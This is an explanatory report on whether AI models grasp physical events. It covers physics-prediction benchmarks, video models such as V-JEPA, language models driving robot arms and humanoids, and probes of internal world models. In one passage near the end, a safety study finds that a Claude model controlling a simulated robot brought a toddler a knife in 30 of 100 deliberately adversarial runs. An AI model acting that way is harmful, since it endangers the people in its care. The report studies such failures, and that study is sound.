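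The models had no tools. They answered once without help and once with a hint that set out the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, but not the answer. The table shows results for some of the 30 models on a set of 124 drawings.

| Model | Deciding person, no help | Both drawings fully right, no help | Deciding person, with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
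| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 69% | 27% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 16% | 90% |

With so few drawings, differences of a few points between models mean little. Without help, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right about the deciding person in 75% of the full set of 854 drawings, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 61%.

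Misreading the drawings explains little of this. Three Claude models were right 60–64% of the time when given exact coordinates in words, compared with 57–59% when given pictures. A hint that pointed to the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 59% to 65%, while the full calculation raised it to 91%. Ferrara concludes that the models can use the deciding quantity but don't produce it themselves.

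That conclusion may be a little too strong, because the most detailed hint told the models how to do the calculation and also gave them speeds and other values that can't be read off a still picture. A model could try to estimate these values from the stated rules, but Ferrara did not measure how well the models did so. The models were clearly overconfident, though. When four Claude models put the chance of death at 80% or more, or 20% or less, they were right only about 60% of the time.

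Ferrara didn't test people, so the results can't show that models are worse than humans. People find some problems of this kind easy. Epoch AI's *VPCT* uses 100 drawings of a ball rolling down ramps towards three buckets, and three volunteers got every one right. But DominoBench's scenes are deliberately close to a tipping point, like the delicately balanced tower that Battaglia's participants wrongly expected to fall. Most people would probably struggle to tell whether a slightly wider counterweight holds up a seesaw.

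GPT-6 Astra scored 75%, well above chance, on newly generated scenes that nobody had described before, so it must have some ability to predict unfamiliar physical events. But because the model takes images, the score doesn't show that it could have gained this ability from text.

### Predicting video without words

Another kind of model learns by predicting video instead of text. The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how V-JEPA works and reports a test of it based on a method that psychologists use with infants.

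V-JEPA does not predict every pixel. Someone who watches a ball roll past a tree can predict where the ball will go but not how each leaf will move, and predicting the leaves would teach them little about how balls move. V-JEPA avoids having to predict such details in three steps.

1. One network, the *encoder*, turns the video into a list of numbers that represents its content in a more abstract form.
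2. The training hides part of the video, and a second network, the *predictor*, predicts the numbers for the missing part from the rest.
3. The training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. This favours representations that keep what is predictable, such as the ball's path, and drop details such as the leaves.

After training, the same error works as a measure of surprise. At each moment *t*,

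surprise = ‖ predicted representation at *t* − actual representation at *t* ‖,

where the bars stand for the distance between the two. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. A model that has learned that hidden objects persist should make a larger error at the moment when the ball ought to reappear.

Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted it as right if its predictions were further off for the impossible one. It was right 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, but only 66% and 62% of the time on two others. On single videos from IntPhys, it did at least as well as people on every property tested. Its training videos had no physics lessons or labels. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance. That is less than 1% of the time LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

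The results for individual physical principles are less consistent. The table shows how often a smaller version of V-JEPA identified the impossible video in GRASP, the test where the overall score was 66%. The untrained networks' results show how well a model could score using only simple visual clues.

| Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | 75% | 55% |
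| Permanence | 71% | 54% |
| Continuity | 65% | 55% |
| Inertia | 62% | 54% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain for solidity or collisions, which Garrido and colleagues attribute mainly to the low frame rate at which it processes video. By contrast, infants at two and a half months seem to expect objects to be solid, while their expectations about gravity and inertia develop later. V-JEPA may reach some of the same expectations as people, but it doesn't seem to acquire them in the same order or to the same degree.

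Its success on IntPhys also doesn't guarantee success in richer scenes. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, which uses more complex virtual scenes to test permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. Most models scored about 50%, or chance level, while people were almost always right. Those scores date from June 2025, before the models in the DominoBench table came out.

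### The same score for different reasons

A later version, V-JEPA 2, almost matches people on Physion, a test in which the viewer sees the first part of a simulated scene and predicts whether two objects will touch. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. However, its answer differed from most people's on 26.4% of the 1,200 videos.

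The researchers contrast this with the 4.8% disagreement between two groups of people. This exaggerates the difference because each group's answer was a majority vote of about 50 people, which smooths out individual opinions. Two systems with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 39% of the videos, so the model shares some of people's mistakes.

V-JEPA 2's performance relative to people varied by type of scene. It beat them by about 12 percentage points on scenes with linked objects, but lost by about 12 on rolling and sliding and by about 10 on dominoes. Li and colleagues suggest that it relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. A model trained only on still images scored 67% under the same conditions, which is one sign of this. All of these models had also received extra training on about 8,000 labelled scenes of the same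 types, so their scores don't come purely from training on ordinary videos.

### Video generators

A similar question applies to systems that generate video, since a convincing clip of a breaking glass might come from knowledge of glass or from imitation of other clips. Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, tested six generators, including OpenAI's Sora, on fluids, optics, magnetism, heat and solid objects. They succeeded on some of the tests, but their physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. These were early generators, and current systems may do better.

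Researchers can also give the infant test directly to a video generator. *PhiZero* (2026) describes how to score a model by whether it assigns a higher probability to the physically possible video in each pair from IntPhys 2. It also describes a test that compares ordinary videos with the same videos played backwards, in which, for example, broken glasses would reassemble. Neither test depends on how attractive the model's pictures are.

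### Does watching teach what text does not?

V-JEPA learned from video alone that objects persist and need support. This is evidence against the claim that a learner must act to gain these expectations, though V-JEPA's training videos showed people acting. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) note in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that V-JEPA's results suggest people could, in principle, learn physics this way too. The title of a 2025 opinion paper expresses more doubt: *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*.

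It is much less clear that video supplies something text cannot. Garrido and colleagues tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, on the IntPhys pairs, and both did little better than untrained networks. But these models had learned from images and video as well as text, so a lack of visual data doesn't explain the result. It may matter more that they had not been trained to predict how a video continues. They also had to answer a question in words, while V-JEPA only had to produce a larger error on the impossible video.

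A clear win for video models would not settle the matter, because object permanence and support are easy to put into words, and a text-only model might pass if it read a description of each scene. Video has a more obvious advantage for things that people rarely describe precisely, such as how a cloth folds or how far a ball bounces. Yet V-JEPA 2 was right about cloth-like objects only 61% of the time, compared with 68% for people. Nobody has yet compared a text-only model and a video model on the same unfamiliar events, with the events presented to each model in the form that suits it best.

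### Letting a simulator do the work

A language model can predict how an object will fall by describing the scene in code, running a physics simulation and reading the result. Mind's Eye, an early system of this kind from 2022, gave a language model the outcome of a simulation before the model answered a physics question.

Language models have trouble using raw simulation results because these list the position of every object at every moment. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) turned these lists into short records of events such as "ball rolls over obstacle". They had a language model write many small programs to detect such events, then kept the programs whose output best reflected the similarities and differences between simulations. With the event records, language models were better at summarising what happened, solving problems and turning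 a goal stated in words into a program that scores attempts. The researchers had to build a separate set of detectors for each of their three simulated environments.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the DominoBench code that built the scenes, ran the physics and labelled the outcomes. It worked under Ferrara's direction and used an existing physics engine. The resulting system gives the correct answer for every drawing, but without tools the same model was right about the deciding person only 61% of the time.

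Whether the combined system's success shows that the model itself understands physics depends on which steps count as understanding. Like Craik's engineer, a language model with a simulator translates the situation into symbols and the result back into a prediction, but the simulator does the reasoning in between. The first translation takes physical knowledge, because the model has to decide which objects matter, how heavy they are and whether friction can be ignored. Engineers also use calculators and software, and people still credit them with understanding bridges.

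On the other hand, the physics engine's programmers supplied its laws of motion. According to the theory of the intuitive physics engine, people run their simulations in their heads, but a language model that calls a program relies on something it may not be able to check. Researchers could test whether a model can check the engine by giving it a faulty one in which unsupported glasses drift upwards. A model that noticed the fault and corrected the code would be using its own physical knowledge, while one that reported that the glass was on the ceiling would only be passing on the engine's result.

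Gravel in a sealed jar would make another good test, since a model that understands jars should recognise that it doesn't need to run the simulator. Until researchers carry out such tests, it is fairest to report scores with and without a simulator separately, as ARC Prize does for tools in its games. For someone who only wants to know whether a shelf will hold, the score with a simulator matters. That score is less informative when a prediction is needed quickly, as with a glass that is already falling, because the model would have only about four-tenths of a second to write the code before the glass hit the floor.

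## What happens when a language model controls a robot?

A simulator can help a language model predict that a glass will fall. Connecting the model to a robot tests whether it can also use what it knows about objects to move them, without having spent a lifetime in a body. However, other software always converts the model's output into motor commands, and in many tests that software handles most of the physical control.

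### Five levels of control

Suppose a robot arm has to push a glass back from the edge of a table. A language model can contribute at any of five levels.

| Level | What the model produces | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subtasks | "Move the glass away from the edge" | Everything from finding the glass to moving the arm |
| Steering a trained controller | Simple commands, or corrections to proposed movements | A separate neural network, trained on movement, works out the details |
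| Writing control code | A program that turns sensor readings into movements | Runs the program |
| Giving gripper positions | Where the gripper should go and which way it should face | Calculates the joint angles and drives the motors |
| Setting joints | An angle or a turning force for every joint | Little more than passing on the commands |

When a model writes control code, the running program determines what the robot does. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that such a program handles only the cases it checks for. If a program for pushing a glass never checks whether the glass is tipping, the robot will keep pushing as it tips.

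When a model gives gripper positions, software turns them into joint angles by a calculation called *inverse kinematics*. For a flat arm with two straight sections of lengths *a* and *b*, reaching a point at distance *r* from the shoulder, the elbow must bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (*r*² − *a*² − *b*²) / 2*ab*.

If the sections are 30 and 40 cm long and the point is 50 cm away, cos θ is 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. Real arms have more joints and need a longer calculation, but it is still geometry, so the answer is the same whether the gripper holds a feather or a full glass. A model that leaves this step to software therefore isn't relying on outside knowledge about glasses. It may be if it leaves the whole push to a trained controller, because training could have taught the controller where to touch a glass and how hard to push.

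A success therefore shows different things depending on the level at which the model controls the robot. Choosing the right subtask shows knowledge of what needs to be done. Giving good gripper positions also shows an ability to judge where objects are and how they will respond when moved. Setting joint angles requires knowledge of the robot's own body too, so a failure at that level is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand how glasses behave. People can catch a glass without deliberately choosing the angle of each joint.

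### From SayCan to the summer of 2026

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early system called SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. SayCan used a language model to break a job into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the model would have the robot fetch a rag and go to the spill. The model could identify a placemat as a poor substitute for a rag, but other software had to produce every movement, which turned out to be the harder problem.

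The following year, Google researchers built RT-2 by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It turned a camera image and an instruction into the gripper's next position and rotation, which made it the first *vision-language-action model*. It handled new situations fairly well, but its largest version could give only one to three commands a second. Its success also couldn't show what a model can learn from text or pictures alone, because RT-2 had learned from demonstrations of the movements themselves.

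In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test, language models controlled a wheeled robot on errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored about 40%, and people scored 95%. The models only had to choose simple commands, so a lack of dexterity doesn't explain the gap.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models at several levels of control. The models first tried to use a simulated arm for kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement of the gripper, the model received new pictures and readings from its force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% across models. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but usually failed before completing the task.

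Legged robots were harder to control. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The best models wrote code that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Slowness can't explain these failures, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their output. In real time, the models would have been 200 to 400 times too slow, since balancing requires about 83 commands a second and they produced one every few seconds.

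The language models did much better on the arm tasks when a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every combination of a language model and the VLA model did worse than the VLA model alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA model never completed alone, some combinations succeeded.

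Many failures came from getting the positions of objects wrong. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor to move around the gripper's camera image, which showed what was at a point and how far away it was. This raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the newest models tested, from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects made little difference. The problem also appeared outside the simulator, when Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot. It judged a small bin to be off to the left and safely out of the way, but the bin was directly ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

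### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within weeks, researchers and enthusiasts had shown it stacking blocks, slicing cucumbers and, after five attempts, painting a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Earlier general-purpose models had mostly given high-level instructions, but Astra specified exactly where the gripper should go.

Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, ahead of models built to control robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives the success rates for Astra and DM0.5, the best specialised model at the time.

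| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra lost on three of the five types, and its lead came from the other two. The benchmark provides no demonstrations for the open tasks, so specialised models can't train on them, and DM0.5 almost always failed them. Astra wasn't trained on any of the benchmark's tasks, and it did about as well on the open tasks as on the generalisation tasks. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded less than 1% of the time overall.

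Astra had an advantage partly because it could tell when something had gone wrong. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that general-purpose models often recovered from a local failure and completed the task. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Astra wrote its own program for controlling a pair of robot arms, including safety stops. It then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time and looked at the result before continuing. *VICTR* still concluded that specialised models were better at carrying out movements.

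A comparison of four general-purpose models in October found the same split. They beat specialised models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at more complicated movements such as pouring and opening doors, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*Upset at the World's Top Arena, RoboColiseum*, headline translated). In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. When told to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both arms.

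### A simulated humanoid at home

In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts, then tried ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

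These totals combine tasks with very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. Laundry may be harder partly because a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, whereas a piano key stays in place and moves in one direction.

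Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation scene. In July, no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up without a trained controller. The uniform success suggests that separate software handled the walking, as it has in other humanoid tests. For example, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, GPT-6 Astra used whole-body controllers trained in advance and beat baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. The walking result is therefore weak evidence of physical skill. The dishwasher result is more informative because it shows a task for which help with walking was not enough.

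### From simulation to real robots

The most favourable simulation results for GPT-6 Astra come from a report led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The researchers let the model study each benchmark's demonstrations and prepare notes, reference pictures and reusable code for itself. They also allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra then succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo's tasks and more than 95% of the tasks in some easier benchmarks.

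Extra steps helped because a failed attempt in a simulator usually does no lasting harm. They roughly tripled the success rate on RoboDojo, but they couldn't undo every mistake. When a cup tipped over and spilled, Astra put it upright and resumed pouring, even though the liquid was already on the table.

The team then tested the model on eight real robots, including single arms and a humanoid. This time the model had no demonstrations, only human-written instructions about the robot and sometimes the task. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up rigid objects and put them somewhere else. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots.

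Differences between simulated and real physics may explain little of this drop. For *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of two real robot arms, a table and the objects on it, matching details such as weight and friction. They gave GPT-6 Astra the same 16 household tasks in simulation and on the real setup, with three attempts at each.

| What the task requires | Examples | Real | Simulated |
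|---|---|---|---|
| Placing and aligning | Nesting cups, hanging a hat | 80% | 67% |
| Also controlling force with one grip | Pouring marbles, lifting jelly | 48% | 48% |
| Also changing grip along the way | Unscrewing a bottle cap, sweeping up scattered blocks | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. Three attempts per task are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the agreement suggests that a careful simulation is a reasonable guide to real performance when the conditions match. SenseTime's simulations gave the model demonstrations and unlimited time to think, which a model seldom has when it controls a real robot.

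Other real-world results fit this pattern. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in more than 2,000 trials and reported 76% success on one simulated benchmark but 40% on real robots. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) improved the software around the model, and the system succeeded in 15 of 20 real attempts. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but arranged flowers in only three of five attempts and completed a dish-washing task in two of five. Most of the dish-washing failures happened because it couldn't locate a small tap switch precisely.

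### Minutes per movement

Robots controlled by language models are very slow, even when they succeed. In Galbot's tests, a 30-second simulated walk took 250 requests to the model, each lasting about 40 seconds. The computation took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulated robot was frozen in mid-stride for most of that time. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per task, but in the SenseTime-led tests Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. On the real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single attempt to handle an object took more than an hour.

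The company Playground is more optimistic in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It reports that the top language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, so a single attempt took roughly 3 minutes and cost roughly $12. Playground projects that if progress since September continues for a year, the model will complete nine in ten of these tasks. Each completed task would then take only slightly more time and money than a single attempt.

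Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject, and a three-month trend is a weak basis for a twelve-month forecast. The current figures are more useful. A robot controlled by a language model takes half an hour to clear a table, at a cost of $115. That is too slow and expensive for routine work, although a laboratory might accept the price for an unusual task that no specialised robot can do.

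### Where the late-2026 gains came from

Models went from completing at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks in July to leading a robot benchmark in September. The benchmarks and harnesses differ, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing those two results. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took the same test, and their scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. Better vision, more general reasoning, skill at writing code and training on robot data could each have contributed.

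Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that success depends on vision. They tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated tasks, three times each, changing one thing at a time. With sharper pictures, its success rate rose from 65% to 83%. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, the rate dropped to 30%. They also asked the model where objects were, and its estimates were more accurate in roughly the same conditions in which it succeeded more often.

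The estimates were still off by about 9 cm on average, far too much to pick up a glass in a single movement. The error fell to about 7 cm when the camera moved closer, and during a task the model could look again after each movement and correct itself. So good vision probably isn't enough without the ability to use it. In one example from the SenseTime-led report, a robot had to put a flower in a vase, but its own arm blocked its wrist camera's view of the vase. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera could see the vase's mouth, and then put the flower in. The researchers point out that human demonstrations rarely include this, because people operating a robot usually watch the scene with their own eyes.

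That behaviour is also evidence for general reasoning, as is the model's success on tasks without demonstrations. ARC Prize found the same ability to learn from feedback in games unrelated to robots. In July, Berman and colleagues had already noticed that newer models outperformed older ones mostly on second and later attempts, and were often no better on the first. They included a new pinball-like game to make sure the models weren't reproducing solutions from their training data.

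Astra also did better when it could write code. When Wu and colleagues asked it for joint angles, it usually wrote a program to calculate them from a gripper position. When they didn't let it write code, its success rate dropped from 43% to 20%. It also did worse when it had to specify every small step of a movement instead of the destination. They conclude that its strength is judging where the gripper should go, not knowledge of detailed movements, though they accept that part of the difference may arise because long lists of numbers are awkward to produce.

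Playground tested whether coding skill could explain the most recent gains. It rates robot controllers on a scale where a lead of *D* points means that the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark are

10<sup>*D*/400</sup> to 1.

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Across 21 language models, the better coders usually had higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher, which multiplies its odds by three. Accounting for general intelligence scores barely changed these results. Other new models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, rated close to their predictions.

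Playground believes the laboratories have been training these models specifically for robots, but says its public results can't yet identify the cause. Better vision would produce the same pattern, since coding tests hardly measure vision. The prediction is also based on models released before October, so the finding concerns the November models and doesn't explain how GPT-6 Astra became good at controlling robots in September.

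The laboratories haven't disclosed enough to establish whether these models were trained on robot data. Writing for Anthropic in July, Berman and colleagues described a chat model "with no robotics training", but they were referring to the models they tested, which came out before Fable 5.2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists only broad categories of training data. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* by Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), a December post on Anthropic's alignment blog, says that models like Claude were not built specifically for robots, but their training could still have included robot data. OpenAI employs robotics researchers, one of whom set up the bridge painting, but that doesn't show what data Astra was trained on.

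The evidence so far suggests that better vision and the ability to correct mistakes explain much of the September jump, and that code helped. Robot data plausibly explains part of the November jump. These results don't show that text alone could have been enough, because all the successful models also learned from images. Berman and colleagues came closest to testing how much words can convey when they replaced a model's camera images with written descriptions of the scene. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so by then they were getting information from the images that the descriptions left out.

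If the laboratories did use recordings of robots, the models' success would still be an ability they have now. It would also be evidence against the claim that a learner needs its own body, because a recording shows somebody else's actions. But it would support the view that information about movement has to come from actual movement.

### Latency, hardware and understanding

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists three objections that researchers used to raise against putting language models in full control of robots: the models were too slow, judged space poorly, and lacked causal and physical understanding. He thinks all three are weakening. Some of the remaining failures are stronger evidence than others that physical understanding requires a body.

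When a model controls a robot too slowly, the problem is mostly latency. A model that makes a good decision in 40 seconds would make the same decision sooner on faster hardware, and pausing the simulator while it thinks shows what it would do without the delay. Failing to allow for the delay is a different kind of mistake. The SenseTime-led team watched Astra fry an egg in a simulated kitchen that did not pause. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. A cook who knew how slowly they reacted would have started earlier. A faster model would have saved the egg, but it might still have assumed that nothing changes while it decides.

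Failures of force and contact are harder to judge because the hardware was often inadequate. The arms in Yu's experiment couldn't measure contact force, and the model could set how far the fingers closed but not how hard they squeezed. People stop adjusting their grip properly when their fingertips are numbed. When Zhou and colleagues supplied touch readings, Astra used them to correct its actions. So the model's complete failure to unscrew bottle caps doesn't show that it misunderstands caps. A fairer comparison with people would have them operate the same arms through the same cameras.

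Some failures of contact do fit the argument, however. On a robot with human-like hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After people wrote grasping routines for it, it succeeded in all three. Galbot also found that it struggled to coordinate the fingers when moving an object within a hand. People learn these skills by practice and can rarely put them into words. The cooking pot is a weaker example, because a short written hint fixed the grip. As with the domino drawings, the model seemed able to use the decisive fact but didn't produce it without help.

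Soft objects may be hard for similar reasons. It is hard to describe in words how a shirt will hang from two fingers, and no attempt at the laundry test succeeded. But the evidence from real robots is limited and mixed. Astra failed to lift a piece of jelly in all three attempts, but it handled an orange segment without damage all three times.

The failures that best support the argument involve space and the robot's own body, because they occur in tasks that need neither speed nor a delicate touch. Astra could pick up a hat but never hung it on a rack, in simulation or in reality, because it didn't line up the opening with the branch. Zhou and colleagues designed simulated tasks with simple instructions that required turning and moving an object at the same time, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them. In the simulated kitchen, it held a refrigerator door open with one arm while standing where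 the door blocked the other arm. It then let go to reach inside, and the door swung shut. While the sink overflowed, it kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar gap between describing a situation and acting in it. In written scenarios, five recent Claude models almost always behaved safely. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. The model gave safe answers when the situation was described in words, so it probably knew that toddlers shouldn't have knives, but it couldn't reliably identify the relevant facts from a camera image.

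## Do models have an inner model of the world, and would that be understanding?

The Claude model that brought a toddler a knife in a simulation may have a coherent world model that it failed to apply to a camera image, or it may have many separate rules, some of which work well for written questions. Researchers examine activity inside running networks to find out which is closer to the truth.

### Reading and editing a network's activity

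A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, a long list of numbers, called *activations*, represents each word or part of a word. These numbers result from training, and nobody decides what they mean. To interpret them, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

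score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>.

If the probe is right about new examples, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. In the same way, a low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different reading, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

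In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on a network trained on Othello, a board game for two players with black and white discs. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a player has to know the current colour of each disc to know which moves are legal.

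The network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "A4". It received no rules and no picture of a board. In new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't simply have memorised games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

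Linear probes for the colour of each square got at least 20% of squares wrong. A more flexible probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. Judged by the legal moves in the altered position, the edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, so the predictions can't have come from memorising what follows each familiar position.

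Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Editing also became much simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". After such edits, the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the wrong description.

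### Maps of places and dates

Ordinary text describes a much larger and messier world than Othello, which has 64 squares and exact rules. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a literal map of that world in Llama-2, a family of text-only models (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023). They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each one's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variation in location worldwide and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

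A probe might create such a map even if the activations only showed which country a place was in, because it could learn where each country is and put every place near its centre. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of the probes' training data, then tested the probes on those places. On a scale where guessing gives an error of 0.5, the error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The model therefore seems to represent more than country names, though some of the map's geometry came from the probe.

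The evidence that the models use this information is weaker than the evidence from the Othello model. The smallest Llama-2 model had a single unit whose activity tracked release dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed that unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out.

These results count against the claim that text carries no information about space, since Llama-2 was trained only on text. But a map of where cities are doesn't predict what will happen. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as ingredients of a world model, not as a causal model that changes over time.

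### Good directions from a bad map

A network can give the right answers and pass a probe test without having a coherent map. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example listed the two points and a series of moves, such as north or east. One network was trained only on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying traffic conditions, and a third on random routes.

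Nearly every turn the networks gave was possible, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest available. A probe could also identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues doubted that this was enough. They imagined a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full, but it would know nothing about the board. They therefore measured two other abilities:

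- *Compression*: if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: if two routes lead to different situations, the network should accept the continuations that are possible in one and not the other.

A score of 1 in the table is perfect. The last two columns show the fraction of routes that remained valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another possible one, as a detour would.

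| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share found) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

A typical shortest route had nearly 40 turns. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with detours, about a third of routes that long would have included at least one. About a third of routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes that had one.

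The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and needed flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors can't explain the network's strange map.

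Part of the failure comes from the training data. A network trained only on efficient routes has few examples from which to learn about legal turns that lead the wrong way. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Li's Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both measures, but the one trained on championship games did poorly. Good players make sensible moves, so their games cover fewer of the possibilities.

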